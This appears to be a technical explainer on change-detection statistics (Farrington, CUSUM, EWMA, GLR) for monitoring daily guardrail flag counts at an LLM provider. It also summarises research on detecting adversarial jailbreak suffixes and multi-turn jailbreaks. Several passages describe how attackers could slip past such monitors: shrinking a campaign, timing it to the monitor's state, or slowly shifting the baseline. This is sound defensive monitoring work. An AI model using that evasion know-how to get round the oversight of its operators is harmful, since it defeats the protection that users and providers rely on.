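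This precision was possible because about 78% of the reports the first search selected were real cases, which left the classifier few chances to produce false positives. If a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% had read all five million reports, it would have added about 5,000 false cases, nearly as many as the real ones. The provider's task is harder because these crashes were about 100 times as common as misuse in the running example, and police officers do not word their reports to avoid detection.

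The calibration set must also match the data. Dobi and colleagues recommend drawing it by the same sampling method as the main sample, because error rates can differ between risky and ordinary content. *Catching One in Five* uses the share of defect types that its judge recognised, but the formula needs the share of individual conversation turns. The paper therefore treats its correction, a factor of three to six, as only a rough order of magnitude. The same mismatch would arise if a provider measured sensitivity on a list of known jailbreak templates and applied the result to conversations.

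Another correction, PPI++, does not estimate s and a separately. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains, it starts with the rate of misuse in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the rate at which the judge flags misuse in new data and the rate at which it does so in the labelled sample. This too works poorly if the labelled sample contains almost no misuse, so it also needs stratification.

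### Flag rates in production

The best public figures on flag rates come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are guardrails trained on synthetic examples of permitted and forbidden content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that an early prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic and an improved version refused about 1.74%. Their final system, which covered chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

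That last figure comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Because of sampling error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.55%, which would mean 1,700 to 4,400 flags a day for the provider in the example. A sample this size can show whether a guardrail is tolerable for users, but it is far too small to set a baseline.

Cunningham and colleagues ran a later version on production traffic for a month, from December 1, 2025, in a shadow deployment, which scores real traffic without acting on it. This gave the 0.05% flag rate in the running example. They also list production refusal rates for three other systems:

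| System | Share of traffic refused | Flags a day at 800,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, January 2025 | 0.38% (added refusals) | 3,040 |
| Previous generation, as tested by Cunningham and colleagues | 0.073% | 584 |
| Single classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 0.038% | 304 |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 0.036% | 288 |
| Final system with a probe, January 2026 | 0.050% | 400 |

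If the provider replaced the two-stage system with the final one, daily flags would rise by 112, more than six standard deviations, even if user behavior stayed the same. The final system is also more robust, so a higher flag count can accompany better protection.

These rates are a limited guide for other providers because they come from guardrails against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A provider that also screens for fraud or hacking would get more flags. The rates also do not measure how many flags were correct. The precision of 1.8% depends on an invented figure of 8 misuse conversations a day. With 80 such conversations and the same 400 flags, precision would be 18%.

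### What moves the baseline

An alarm limit of 460 flags is appropriate only on days when the provider should expect 400. Suppose the provider normally gets 440 flags on each weekday and 300 on each weekend day, which still averages 400 a day. On a weekday, the limit is only one standard deviation above normal. On a Sunday, a campaign could add 100 flags and the total would still be only 400, the daily average. If the provider ignored the weekly cycle and calculated the standard deviation from all its daily counts, it would get about 66 instead of 20.

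Traffic growth causes an error that develops more slowly. If traffic grows by 5% a month and the flag rate stays constant, the expected count reaches 463 after three months, and a limit of 460 then triggers an alarm about every second day. Monitoring flags as a share of conversations corrects for growth, but it fails when the mix of conversations changes.

The UK Health Security Agency had this problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes a daily monitor that compared positive tests with total tests. When secondary schools began regular rapid testing in March 2021, the number of tests jumped and the positive share fell. About a week later, testing declined from its peak, the positive share rose again, and the monitor gave more areas its highest alert level.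 The agency decided that the changes in testing were producing false signals and went back to monitoring case numbers alone.

A product launch could do the same to the provider. Suppose it brings 200,000 extra conversations a day, almost none of them flagged, and the flag rate falls from 0.05% to 0.04%. A campaign that adds 40 flags a day would raise the rate only to 0.044%, still below its usual level. When the new users leave, the rate returns to 0.05%, which would look like a 25% increase in misuse against a baseline from the launch period. Tracking both the count and the rate would expose the problem, and separate baselines for each product would remove much of it.

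Guardrail updates produce sudden steps in the baseline. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that one update reduced biology-related "fallbacks", in which the system switches to a less capable model, by about 85%. If biology accounted for 100 of the provider's 400 daily flags, a similar reduction would lower the daily count by more than four standard deviations. Updates can also raise the count. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

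If the provider runs both versions side by side for a week, it will get about 2,800 flags from each, enough to measure the ratio between them to within about 3% and rescale the old baseline. But the ratio may differ by topic, as it clearly would if the change affected only biology.

### Counts that vary more than Poisson

Even when the expected count for each day is correct, real counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts. Statisticians call this overdispersion and measure it with the dispersion φ, the variance divided by the mean, which is 1 for Poisson counts.

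A few heavy users can make daily flag counts vary much more than they would if flags were independent. Suppose a provider sees an average of 400 flags a day, 360 from unconnected users and 40 from heavy users, such as companies running automated scripts. Each heavy user sets off 30 flags in a day, and about four appear every three days. The variance is then 360 + (4/3) × 30² = 1,560, so the standard deviation is close to 40, instead of the 20 expected if flags were independent. Heavy users contribute a tenth of the flags but about three-quarters of the variance. The provider could avoid most of this extra variance by counting each account at most once a day. That would hide a burst from one account, but a separate check on individual accounts should catch it easily.

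With a true standard deviation of 40, a limit of 460 is only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The provider would get a false alarm about every 15 days, instead of about every 650 days as the Poisson model predicts. To restore the longer interval, it would have to raise the limit to about 518. The mean delay in detecting a campaign of 40 extra flags a day would then grow from 6 days to about 40. Accumulating evidence would also take longer, because 20 extra flags a day for 25 days would produce a surplus of 2.5 standard deviations instead of 5.

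Overdispersion also arises when the expected count changes from day to day, for example because a news story leads many people to ask about the same subject. Random swings of about 9% in the expected count would raise the standard deviation from 20 to 40. Four times as many conversations would reduce Poisson noise from 5% of the count to 2.5%, but the 9% swings would remain.

Such swings often last for several days, so counts on neighbouring days are correlated. Under a formula given by Dobi and colleagues, if the correlation between one day and the next is 0.3 and fades geometrically, the variance of a seven-day average is 68% larger than for independent days. They also found that changes in topics and in the judge's decisions often caused more short-term variation than sampling did, so labelling more items would not have helped.

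### The Farrington method

The simplest automatic baseline uses only the recent past. EARS C1, a method from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, sets its limit from the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven counts. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014) shows the weakness of this approach with German salmonella data. An outbreak in 2011 raised the limit so far that the method would have missed a smaller outbreak just afterward.

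The Farrington method addresses this problem along with seasons, growth and overdispersion. Farrington and colleagues published it in 1996, and public health authorities in England and Wales used it for more than twenty years. In 2013, Noufaily, Enki and colleagues, in *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems*, proposed a revised version to reduce false reports. Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, give the formulas for both. For a weekly count, the method works as follows:

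1. **Choose comparable weeks.** The original version takes the same week of the year, and the three weeks on either side of it, from each of the previous five years. That gives 35 counts. The revised version uses almost all the data from those years and estimates a separate level for each of ten periods in the year. It can also leave out the latest 26 weeks, so that an outbreak already under way does not raise its own threshold.
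2. **Fit the expected counts.** The model is log μ = θ + βt, where μ is the expected count, t is time and β is the trend. The revised version adds its seasonal levels to this formula. The variance is φμ, and the method estimates φ from the scatter of the counts around the fit, with a minimum of 1.
3. **Find unusually high counts.** For each past count y, the method calculates an Anscombe residual, s = 1.5 × (y^(2/3) − μ^(2/3)) / (φ^(1/2) × μ^(1/6)), with a small correction for the count's influence on the fit. The residual is roughly the number of standard deviations by which y exceeds μ. (This s is unrelated to sensitivity.)
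4. **Reduce their weight and fit again.** A count with a residual above a set limit gets a weight proportional to 1/s², and all others get equal weight. The limit is 1 in the original version and 2.58 in the revised one.
5. **Set the threshold for the current week.** If μ₀ is the expected count for this week and v is the variance of that estimate, the threshold is U = μ₀ × [1 + (2/3) × z × (φμ₀ + v)^(1/2) / μ₀]^(3/2). For a false alarm probability of 0.5%, z is 2.58. The powers of 2/3 and 3/2 allow for the longer upper tail of count data. The revised version can instead take U from a negative binomial distribution, a common model for overdispersed counts.
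6. **Score the new count.** The exceedance score is (y₀ − μ₀) / (U − μ₀), where y₀ is the new count. A score of 1 or more raises an alarm, and analysts can rank many diseases by their scores.

For the provider's daily count, with μ₀ = 400 and v small enough to ignore, the threshold is about 453 if φ is 1 and 507 if φ is 4. A day with 460 flags therefore raises an alarm if φ is 1, with a score of 1.14, but not if φ is 4, with a score of 0.56.

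The weights determine how much a past campaign affects the baseline. If the expected count is 400 flags and φ is 4, a past day with 600 flags has a residual of about 4.7 and gets about 5% of an ordinary day's weight. A day with 460 flags has a residual of about 1.5. The original version would cut its weight by more than half, while the revised version would leave it unchanged.

The original limit is too strict, since about one normal count in six has a residual above 1. Reducing the weight of these counts lowers both the expected value and the estimated variance, which makes the threshold too low. Enki and colleagues report that this was one of the main reasons for the original version's false alarms, along with its small number of baseline weeks.

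A language model provider will rarely have five comparable years of data, and excluding the latest 26 weeks could leave it with counts from a different model and guardrail. The version by Simms and colleagues is a better fit. It uses daily counts, replaces the seasonal levels with one level for each day of the week, and takes its baseline from 15 to 56 days before the current date. The two-week gap keeps the start of an outbreak out of the baseline, and the method produces thresholds for all 14 days in the gap.

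The short baseline makes the forecasts less certain. With 42 days of counts near 400 and φ = 4, uncertainty about the expected value would raise the provider's threshold by about 20 more flags. The gap also adds error. In the COVID-19 data, forecasts made 14 days ahead had 2.5 times the error of those made one day ahead, though case numbers in an epidemic probably change faster than a provider's normal flag count.

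A long campaign can also distort a short baseline more easily. In *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model*, Zareie, Poorolajal and colleagues (2023) point out that the weights reduce the effect of past outbreaks without eliminating it. Suppose five of the 42 baseline days had 600 flags each. In a simple fit without trend or weekday levels, those days would raise the expected count to 424 and φ from 4 to about 14. Their residuals would be about 2.2, below the revised limit of 2.58, so those days would keep their full weight. The threshold would rise to about 630, and a second campaign of the same size would not trigger an alarm.

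The original limit of 1 would reduce the weight of those five days to about a fifth on the first pass, so the stricter rule has an advantage here. Removing confirmed campaigns from the baseline by hand would be better. Zareie and colleagues consider this impractical for disease surveillance, where one system may follow thousands of organisms, but a provider with a few dozen streams could do it. Manual removal would not help with campaigns that nobody had noticed, including any that an attacker introduced slowly to shift the baseline.

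The Farrington threshold applies to each count separately, so, like the fixed limit, it is poor at detecting small, lasting increases. But its estimates of μ₀ and φ are useful with other rules too. The provider can subtract the expected count from each new count, divide by the standard deviation, and pass the result to a rule that accumulates evidence over several days.

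## Rules that raise the alarm

Once the provider has an expected count and a standard deviation for each day, it needs a rule for deciding when the counts have risen enough to raise an alarm. The simplest rule uses only the latest count, and the others combine it with earlier counts.

The table shows five classical rules applied to the same 14 days of invented counts. The baseline is 400 flags a day with Poisson variation, and a campaign that adds roughly 20 flags a day starts on day 5. The fixed limit has an ARL of about 650 days, as before. The other four thresholds give an ARL of roughly 930 days if only rises can trigger an alarm.

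| Day | Flags (fixed limit) | Moving average (EWMA) | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts | Generalised likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 392 | 398.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 417 | 402.1 | 7 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 405 | 402.7 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 388 | 399.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 431 | 406.0 | 21 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 408 | 406.4 | 19 | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 436 | 412.3 | 45 | 26 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 419 | 413.7 | 54 | 43 | 2.7 |
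| 9 | 402 | 411.3 | 46 | 30 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 441 | 417.3 | 77 | 140 | 3.8 |
| 11 | 428 | 419.4 | 95 | 340 | 4.8 |
| 12 | 413 | 418.1 | 98 | 397 | 4.9 |
| 13 | 434 | 421.3 | 122 | 1,287 | 6.1 |
| 14 | 427 | 422.4 | 139 | 2,964 | 7.0 |
| Threshold | 460 | 419.6 | 100 | 520 | 6.3 |

### The Shewhart limit

A Shewhart chart raises an alarm when the latest count is too far above its expected value:

x > μ₀ + Lσ

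Here x is the count, μ₀ is the expected count, σ is the standard deviation and L is usually 3. For the provider, the limit is 400 + 3 × 20 = 460. The highest count in the table is 441, so this rule misses the campaign for the whole two weeks.

Xie and colleagues give a more general version that uses the log-likelihood ratio. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the latest count's probability if a campaign is under way to its probability if nothing has changed. For Poisson counts, the log-likelihood ratio rises with the count, so a limit on one is equivalent to a limit on the other.

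Among rules with the same false-alarm rate, the Shewhart chart has the highest chance of detecting a change on the day it happens, whatever the size of the rise.

### The exponentially weighted moving average

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, mixes each new count with the previous average:

z = λx + (1 − λ) × (previous z)

With λ = 0.2 and a starting value of 400, day 1 gives 0.2 × 392 + 0.8 × 400 = 398.4. Day 2 gives 0.2 × 417 + 0.8 × 398.4 = 402.1. The latest count has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and the one from ten days earlier about 2%.

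Averaging reduces random variation, so the limit can be much closer to 400. After the first few days, it is

μ₀ + Lσ × √(λ / (2 − λ))

With L = 2.938, the limit is 400 + 2.938 × 20 × 0.333 = 419.6. The average comes within 0.2 of the limit on day 11 and passes it on day 13. A larger λ makes the EWMA behave more like a Shewhart chart, and with λ = 1 the two are the same.

### Page's CUSUM

Page's CUSUM adds up the log-likelihood ratios of successive counts and resets the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative. To use it, the provider must choose the size of campaign it most wants to detect, such as a rise from 400 to 420 flags a day.

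A Poisson distribution with mean μ gives a count x the probability e^(−μ) × μ^x / x!. Dividing the probability for a mean of 420 by the one for 400 cancels x!, and taking logarithms leaves

ℓ(x) = x × log(420/400) − (420 − 400) = 0.0488x − 20

where log is the natural logarithm. This is zero when x = 20 / 0.0488 = 409.9, or about 410. Counts above 410 are evidence for the campaign, and counts below it are evidence against it. This break-even count is the reference value. Dividing ℓ by 0.0488 expresses the sum in flags:

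C = max(0, previous C + x − 410)

On day 5 the sum is 0 + 431 − 410 = 21. On day 6 it is 21 + 408 − 410 = 19, and on day 7 it is 19 + 436 − 410 = 45. On day 13 it reaches 122, passing the threshold of 100, which is five standard deviations of a daily count.

The sum was last at zero on day 4, which suggests that the campaign began on day 5. The nine counts since then average 410 + 122/9 = 423.6, so the campaign seems to be adding about 24 flags a day.

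Manuals usually standardise the counts first by subtracting μ₀ and dividing by σ. The reference value then becomes an allowance k, measured in standard deviations. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift the user wants to detect. For a rise of 20 flags, k is 0.5, which matches the Poisson result of 410.

A smaller k suits smaller campaigns. With the reference value at 405 and the threshold adjusted to keep the same ARL, the provider would detect 10 extra flags a day in about 30 days instead of 38, but 40 extra flags a day in about five days instead of four. To detect falls in the number of flags, the provider can run a second CUSUM that adds 390 − x each day.

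After an alarm, the provider may block the campaign and restart the monitor. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes restarting the sum at half its threshold, so that the monitor raises another alarm sooner if the fix has failed. With k = 0.5 and a threshold of five standard deviations, this reduces the mean time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 observations to 6.35. The mean time to a false alarm falls only from 465 observations to 430.

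### The Shiryaev–Roberts rule

CUSUM judges a campaign by its most likely starting day. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule adds up the evidence for every possible starting day. Its statistic R also has a simple daily update:

R = (1 + previous R) × e^ℓ(x)

On day 4, R is 1.15. The 431 flags on day 5 are 2.8 times as likely with a mean of 420 as with a mean of 400, so R becomes (1 + 1.15) × 2.8 = 6.0. On day 13, R rises from 397 to 1,287.

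When nothing has changed, R grows by exactly one a day on average, so a threshold of 930 would guarantee an ARL of at least 930 days. R usually jumps well past the threshold when it crosses, so a threshold of about 520 is enough here.

Whether this rule is better than CUSUM depends on how one measures the delay. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) explains that CUSUM is optimal for Lorden's worst-case delay, while Shiryaev–Roberts is optimal for a delay averaged over the possible change points. In the table, both rules raise the alarm on the same day.

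### The generalised likelihood ratio

CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts both need a campaign size in advance. The generalised likelihood ratio, or GLR, estimates it from the data. For each possible starting day, the rule finds the campaign size that fits the counts best, and it then keeps the starting day with the strongest evidence. If S is the total for the latest n days, the evidence for a rise over those days is

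S × log(S / (n × μ₀)) − (S − n × μ₀)

as long as S is greater than n × μ₀. On day 13, the latest nine days total 3,812 flags, compared with an expected 3,600. The formula gives 6.1, just below the threshold of 6.3. On day 14, the latest ten days total 4,239, which gives 7.0 and an alarm. The estimated size is then 24 extra flags a day, starting on day 5.

The GLR threshold has to be higher because trying many sizes produces more chance matches. In the same units, the CUSUM threshold of 100 flags is only 4.9. Comparing how many surplus flags each rule needs over different periods shows what the provider gains and loses:

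| Period | Surplus needed by CUSUM | Surplus needed by GLR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 110 | 73 |
| 10 days | 200 | 227 |
| 40 days | 500 | 451 |

CUSUM needs less evidence than GLR to raise an alarm when a surge lasts about ten days, which is close to the time CUSUM takes to detect the campaign it was designed for. GLR needs less evidence when a surge is very short or very long. For example, a single day with 500 flags would trigger GLR, but it would only raise CUSUM from zero to 90, below its alarm threshold.

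Xie and colleagues point out that GLR usually has no simple update from one observation to the next, so it has to be recomputed from earlier data each time. A common solution is to consider only recent days as possible starting days for a campaign. With one count a day, checking the last 60 days would take almost no computing time. Another option is to average the evidence over several campaign sizes instead of choosing the one that fits best.

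### Delays for the same shift

The textbook chapter gives mean times to an alarm for normally distributed data. The table below converts the chapter's shifts into flags for the provider, at 20 flags per standard deviation. The charts are two-sided, so they detect both rises and falls. The first day of the campaign counts as day one of the delay.

| Extra flags a day | Shewhart, L = 3 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, threshold 5σ | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | EWMA, λ = 0.4 |
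|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ARL) | 370.4 | 465.4 | 465.5 | 370.4 |
| 10 | 155.2 | 38.0 | 40.4 | 58.5 |
| 20 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 60 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The Shewhart column follows from the normal distribution. A normal value falls more than three standard deviations from its mean, in either direction, with probability 0.0027, so the average time between false alarms is 1/0.0027, or about 370 days. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, the upper limit is only two standard deviations above the new mean. The daily chance of an alarm is then about 0.0228, and the mean delay is 44 days.

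The earlier table gave 39 days for a limit of 460 because it used Poisson counts, which exceed a high limit more often than the normal distribution predicts. The ARL in that table was longer, at about 650 days, because the rule ignored falls. Likewise, a CUSUM that detects only rises has an ARL of about 930 days, twice the 465 days for the two-sided version.

For 20 extra flags a day, CUSUM is about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and also produces fewer false alarms. It loses its speed advantage for large shifts. At 60 extra flags a day, CUSUM takes 2.6 days and the Shewhart chart takes 2.0. The EWMA with λ = 0.2 performs almost the same as CUSUM throughout, so a provider could choose whichever its staff find easier to read. With λ = 0.4, the EWMA detects large campaigns sooner but small ones somewhat later.

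### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, established how short the delay can be when false alarms are very rare, and CUSUM achieves that limit. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for any ARL, meaning that no rule with at least the same ARL has a shorter average delay in Lorden's worst case.

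Lorden's limit depends on how different the data become. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation after the change:

D = Σ f₁(x) × log(f₁(x) / f₀(x))

where f₀ and f₁ are the distributions before and after the change, and the sum covers every possible count. For a Poisson count that rises from 400 to 420, D = 420 × log(1.05) − 20 = 0.49. Each day of the campaign therefore adds about half a unit of evidence on average.

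When the ARL is long, the shortest possible delay is approximately

delay ≈ log(ARL) / D

For an ARL of 930 days, this formula gives 6.84 / 0.49 = 13.9 days, about a third more than the 10.4 days in the textbook table. It becomes accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. A closer approximation, (log(ARL × D) − 1) / D, gives 10.4 days.

The simple formula is still useful for judging how delays change. A tenfold increase in the ARL adds log(10) / 0.49 = 4.7 days. Campaign size matters more, because D is roughly proportional to its square. D is 1.94 for 40 extra flags a day and 0.12 for 10. A campaign half the size therefore takes three to four times as long to detect, even with a CUSUM designed for the smaller size.

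*Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) derives Lorden's worst case by letting the start of the change depend on everything observed so far. CUSUM's guarantee therefore covers a campaign operator who can see the provider's counts and waits until the sum is at zero to begin.

### Assumptions that real traffic breaks

Moustakides's result requires independent observations, known distributions before and after the change, and a change that lasts. A provider's traffic will usually break all of these conditions.

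CUSUM is very sensitive to errors in the baseline, because it adds the same small error to its running total every day. If the true normal level is 405 instead of 400, the provider will get a false alarm about every 140 days instead of every 930. At 410, it will get one every 38 days. Traffic that grows by 5% a month would take the count from 400 to 405 in about a week, so the reference value has to move with the expected count.

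Even a stable baseline is an estimate. In the textbook chapter's example, the EWMA multiplier L is 2.938 if the mean and standard deviation are known. If they are estimated from 100 earlier observations, L has to rise to 3.384 to give 90% confidence that the ARL is at least 465.

Correlation between days also causes false alarms, because a few high days in a row look like a campaign. A correlation of 0.3 between consecutive days reduces CUSUM's ARL from 930 days to about 90, by a rough calculation. One remedy is to compute each day's log-likelihood ratio given the counts on previous days. Lai proved that a CUSUM of this kind is still asymptotically optimal under certain conditions. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work.

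Overdispersion weakens the evidence in each count. *Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity* (Polunchenko, Tartakovsky and Mukhopadhyay, 2012) compares detection rules for a normal distribution whose variance is a fixed multiple of its mean. The dispersion φ is such a multiple. If φ is 4, the break-even count in this model is about 412, but a flag above it provides only about a quarter as much evidence. To keep an ARL of 930 days, the provider would have to accept a delay of about 30 days in detecting the campaign of 20 extra flags.

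The distribution after the change is the hardest to know because it depends on what attackers do next. The logarithmic law also assumes that this distribution stays fixed as the ARL grows. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) show in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* that the law fails against an attacker who knows the ARL and shrinks the attack as the ARL grows.

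If the counts do not follow a convenient distribution, the provider can use a distribution-free rule or learn the log-likelihood ratio from examples. *DeepLLR-CUSUM* (2025) learns the ratio by training a small neural network to distinguish data from before and after a change. It uses the network's output as ℓ and sets the threshold by resampling blocks of data to reach a chosen ARL. On hourly network traffic and synthetic changes, its average delay was 1.2 to 1.3 observations, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 for a CUSUM that assumed normally distributed data and 28 to 55 for one based on the errors of a neural forecasting model.

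The improvement over the ordinary CUSUM is small. Such short delays also mean the changes were large, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method would detect 20 extra flags a day. Training the network also requires examples of changed data, and a provider may have none for a new kind of jailbreak. This method would be most useful for recurring campaigns, where past cases could serve as training data.

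### Bursts, steps and ramps

An automated search for a bypass produces a burst so large that a Shewhart chart, a CUSUM or an EWMA would detect it. The Shewhart chart is the simplest option and needs no guess about the burst's size. A burst of 5,000 flags would push a CUSUM to about 5,000, and the sum would then fall by only about 10 a day. Unless someone reset it, the CUSUM would stay above its threshold, and so be useless, for more than a year. An EWMA with λ = 0.2 would return below its limit in under three weeks.

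One operator working through many accounts produces a step, the kind of change CUSUM was designed to detect. According to the textbook chapter, many users run a CUSUM and a Shewhart chart together. The two would produce more false alarms than either alone, but a provider could avoid most of the extra ones by raising the Shewhart limit to 480. Ordinary Poisson variation would exceed that limit less than once in 50 years, but a burst of thousands of flags would still trigger an alarm.

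A jailbreak that spreads online produces a ramp. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, describes detecting gradual shifts and trends as the main use of CUSUM. In the earlier example, which grows by two flags a day, the CUSUM in the table would take roughly two weeks to raise the alarm, compared with about 18 days for the limit of 460. The difference is modest because this ramp soon becomes large enough for any rule to detect, but it would be larger for a jailbreak that spread more slowly. Moustakides's proof does not cover ramps, and a GLR rule that fitted a slope instead of a step could do better.

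### Shorter time bins

Hourly counts can reveal a burst the same day, but they barely speed up detection of a small step. The 20 extra flags a day become 0.83 an hour, and D falls from 0.49 a day to 0.02 an hour. Evidence still accumulates at the same rate per day, so an hourly CUSUM with the same ARL in days has an average delay of about ten days. Its reference value is 410/24 = 17.1 flags an hour, and its threshold has to rise from 100 to nearly 120 because the hourly sum has more chances to cross it.

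A Shewhart chart gets much worse with hourly counts, because it uses only the latest hour. An hourly limit of 34 flags gives an ARL of about 700 days, close to that of the daily limit of 460 flags, but the mean delay in detecting the step grows from 39 days to about 280. Longer bins help. In the textbook chapter, a Shewhart chart of averages over five readings needed about 22 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 44 for a chart of single readings and 10 for CUSUM.

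Hourly monitoring also needs a more detailed baseline. Use varies over the day as well as the week, so the provider would have to estimate 168 hourly levels instead of seven daily ones. If it set the overnight levels too low, a CUSUM could build up a false surplus every night. The provider could sensibly use a Shewhart limit on hourly counts to detect bursts and a CUSUM on daily counts to detect smaller increases.

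### Change detection inside one conversation

The same mathematics can help find the point within a prompt or conversation where an attack begins. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) applies CUSUM to token entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word fragment. It targets harmful requests followed by a machine-generated suffix that gets the model to comply. Such a suffix often raises the entropy and keeps it high.

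The detector takes its baseline from the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions to the model. It standardises the entropy at each token of the user's message and adds up the results. If the sum passes a threshold, the detector flags the prompt and estimates that the suffix began just after the sum was last at zero.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested CUSUM on six open models, with 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts for each. Because many earlier detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, they chose harmless prompts with perplexity similar to that of the more fluent attacks. On Llama-2-7B, CUSUM's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best detector based on perplexity within short windows. Across the six models, CUSUM's advantage ranged from almost nothing to 0.08.

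Most of the improvement came from accumulating evidence. When the researchers applied CUSUM to a perplexity-based signal instead, the F1 score rose to 0.87. About 80% of the flagged prompts were attacks in which the alarm came inside the suffix, and the other 20% were harmless. Half of the test prompts were attacks, so the share of correct alarms would be far lower in ordinary traffic.

Neighbouring tokens are strongly dependent and entropy is not a log-likelihood ratio, so Alshaalan and Rodrigues do not claim that their detector is optimal. In their main tests they set the allowance k to zero, which removes the downward drift that normally keeps the sum near zero. Long harmless prompts are therefore more likely than short ones to cause false alarms.

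*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to the turns of a conversation to detect jailbreaks that begin innocently and approach the harmful request over several messages. The system uses a model's internal activations to give each turn a risk score. It converts the score to log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations and adds the result to a running sum. It raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. If the sum is high but below the threshold, a second model simulates possible next turns, some typical of attacks and some harmless. A large difference between the two sets of simulations also raises an alarm.

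On three collections of such jailbreaks, SafeDream raised its alarm an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied. Five guardrails that judged each turn separately usually raised theirs after the harmful answer. SafeDream wrongly flagged between 6.6% and 8.0% of harmless conversations. Using CUSUM within a single conversation involves the usual tradeoff between speed and false alarms. On the largest collection, removing it increased the average warning from 1.11 to 1.49 turns but raised the false positive rate from 7.9% to 13.8%.

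The provider uses these detectors to decide whether to interrupt a single conversation, so they do not show whether attacks have become more common across the service. At SafeDream's false alarm rate of 7.9%, the provider would interrupt about 63,000 harmless conversations a day. It could count the alarms and use the daily total as another stream, but the random variation in 63,000 false alarms would be at least 240 a day. A campaign of 20 conversations a day would be much harder to detect in that total than among the guardrail's 400 flags.

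## Setting a false alarm budget

A provider can work out its alarm thresholds from the hours its analysts have to investigate alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that an alarm takes six hours to investigate and the team can spare six hours a week for false ones. The team can then handle one false alarm a week in total, however many streams the provider watches.

If K streams all have the same ARL, they produce K / ARL false alarms a day on average. The ARL each stream needs is therefore

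ARL = K × (hours per alarm) / (hours available per day)

Suppose the provider watches 500 streams. With an ARL of 370 days, the usual figure for a three-sigma chart, one stream gives about one false alarm a year, but 500 streams give 500/370 ≈ 1.35 a day. Investigating them would take 57 hours a week. Limiting false alarms to one a week across all streams would require an ARL of 500 × 7 = 3,500 days for each stream, or nearly ten years.

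Raising the ARL from 370 to 3,500 days adds fairly little delay. Under the logarithmic approximation, the delay grows by a factor of log(3,500)/log(370) = 1.38. For a campaign that raises a stream by one standard deviation, each day's count adds about 0.5 units of evidence, so the delay grows from 11.8 to 16.3 days. The closer approximation gives 8.4 and 12.9 days, a larger relative increase but the same 4.5 extra days. With an allowance of half a standard deviation, the CUSUM threshold has to rise from about 4.1 to 6.3 standard deviations. With a fixed daily limit, the delay would grow much more, from about 27 days to 138.

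Correlation between streams does not change the average number of false alarms per week, because averages add up whether or not the streams are independent. It does affect when the alarms occur. A news story that raises 40 related streams could set off many of their alarms on the same day. Even with independent streams, about 37% of weeks would have no false alarms and one week in twelve would have three or more.

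### Four promises a monitor can make

The ARL is only one way to limit false alarms. In the table, T is the time of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the example figures are possible targets.

| Promise | Condition | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long mean time to a false alarm | Average of T is at least A | 3,500 days per stream | When the false alarms come |
| A small chance of a false alarm within a fixed period | P(T ≤ m) is at most p | 1% per stream in 30 days | What happens after the period |
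| A small chance of ever having one | P(T is finite) is at most α | 5% over the monitor's life | How long late campaigns run |
| A small share of false alarms among all alarms | Average of false alarms / all alarms is at most q | 20% of the streams reported | The number of false alarms |

A false alarm rate that is low for one stream can still produce many false alarms across 500. If false alarms arrive at a steady rate, a stream with an ARL of 3,500 days has a 0.9% chance of a false alarm in 30 days. Across 500 independent streams, the provider would expect 4.3 false alarms in the same period, with a nearly 99% chance of at least one. Keeping that chance below 10% would require an ARL of roughly 150,000 days per stream, which would add 7.5 days to the delay for the one-standard-deviation campaign.

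### Why a long ARL allows early false alarms

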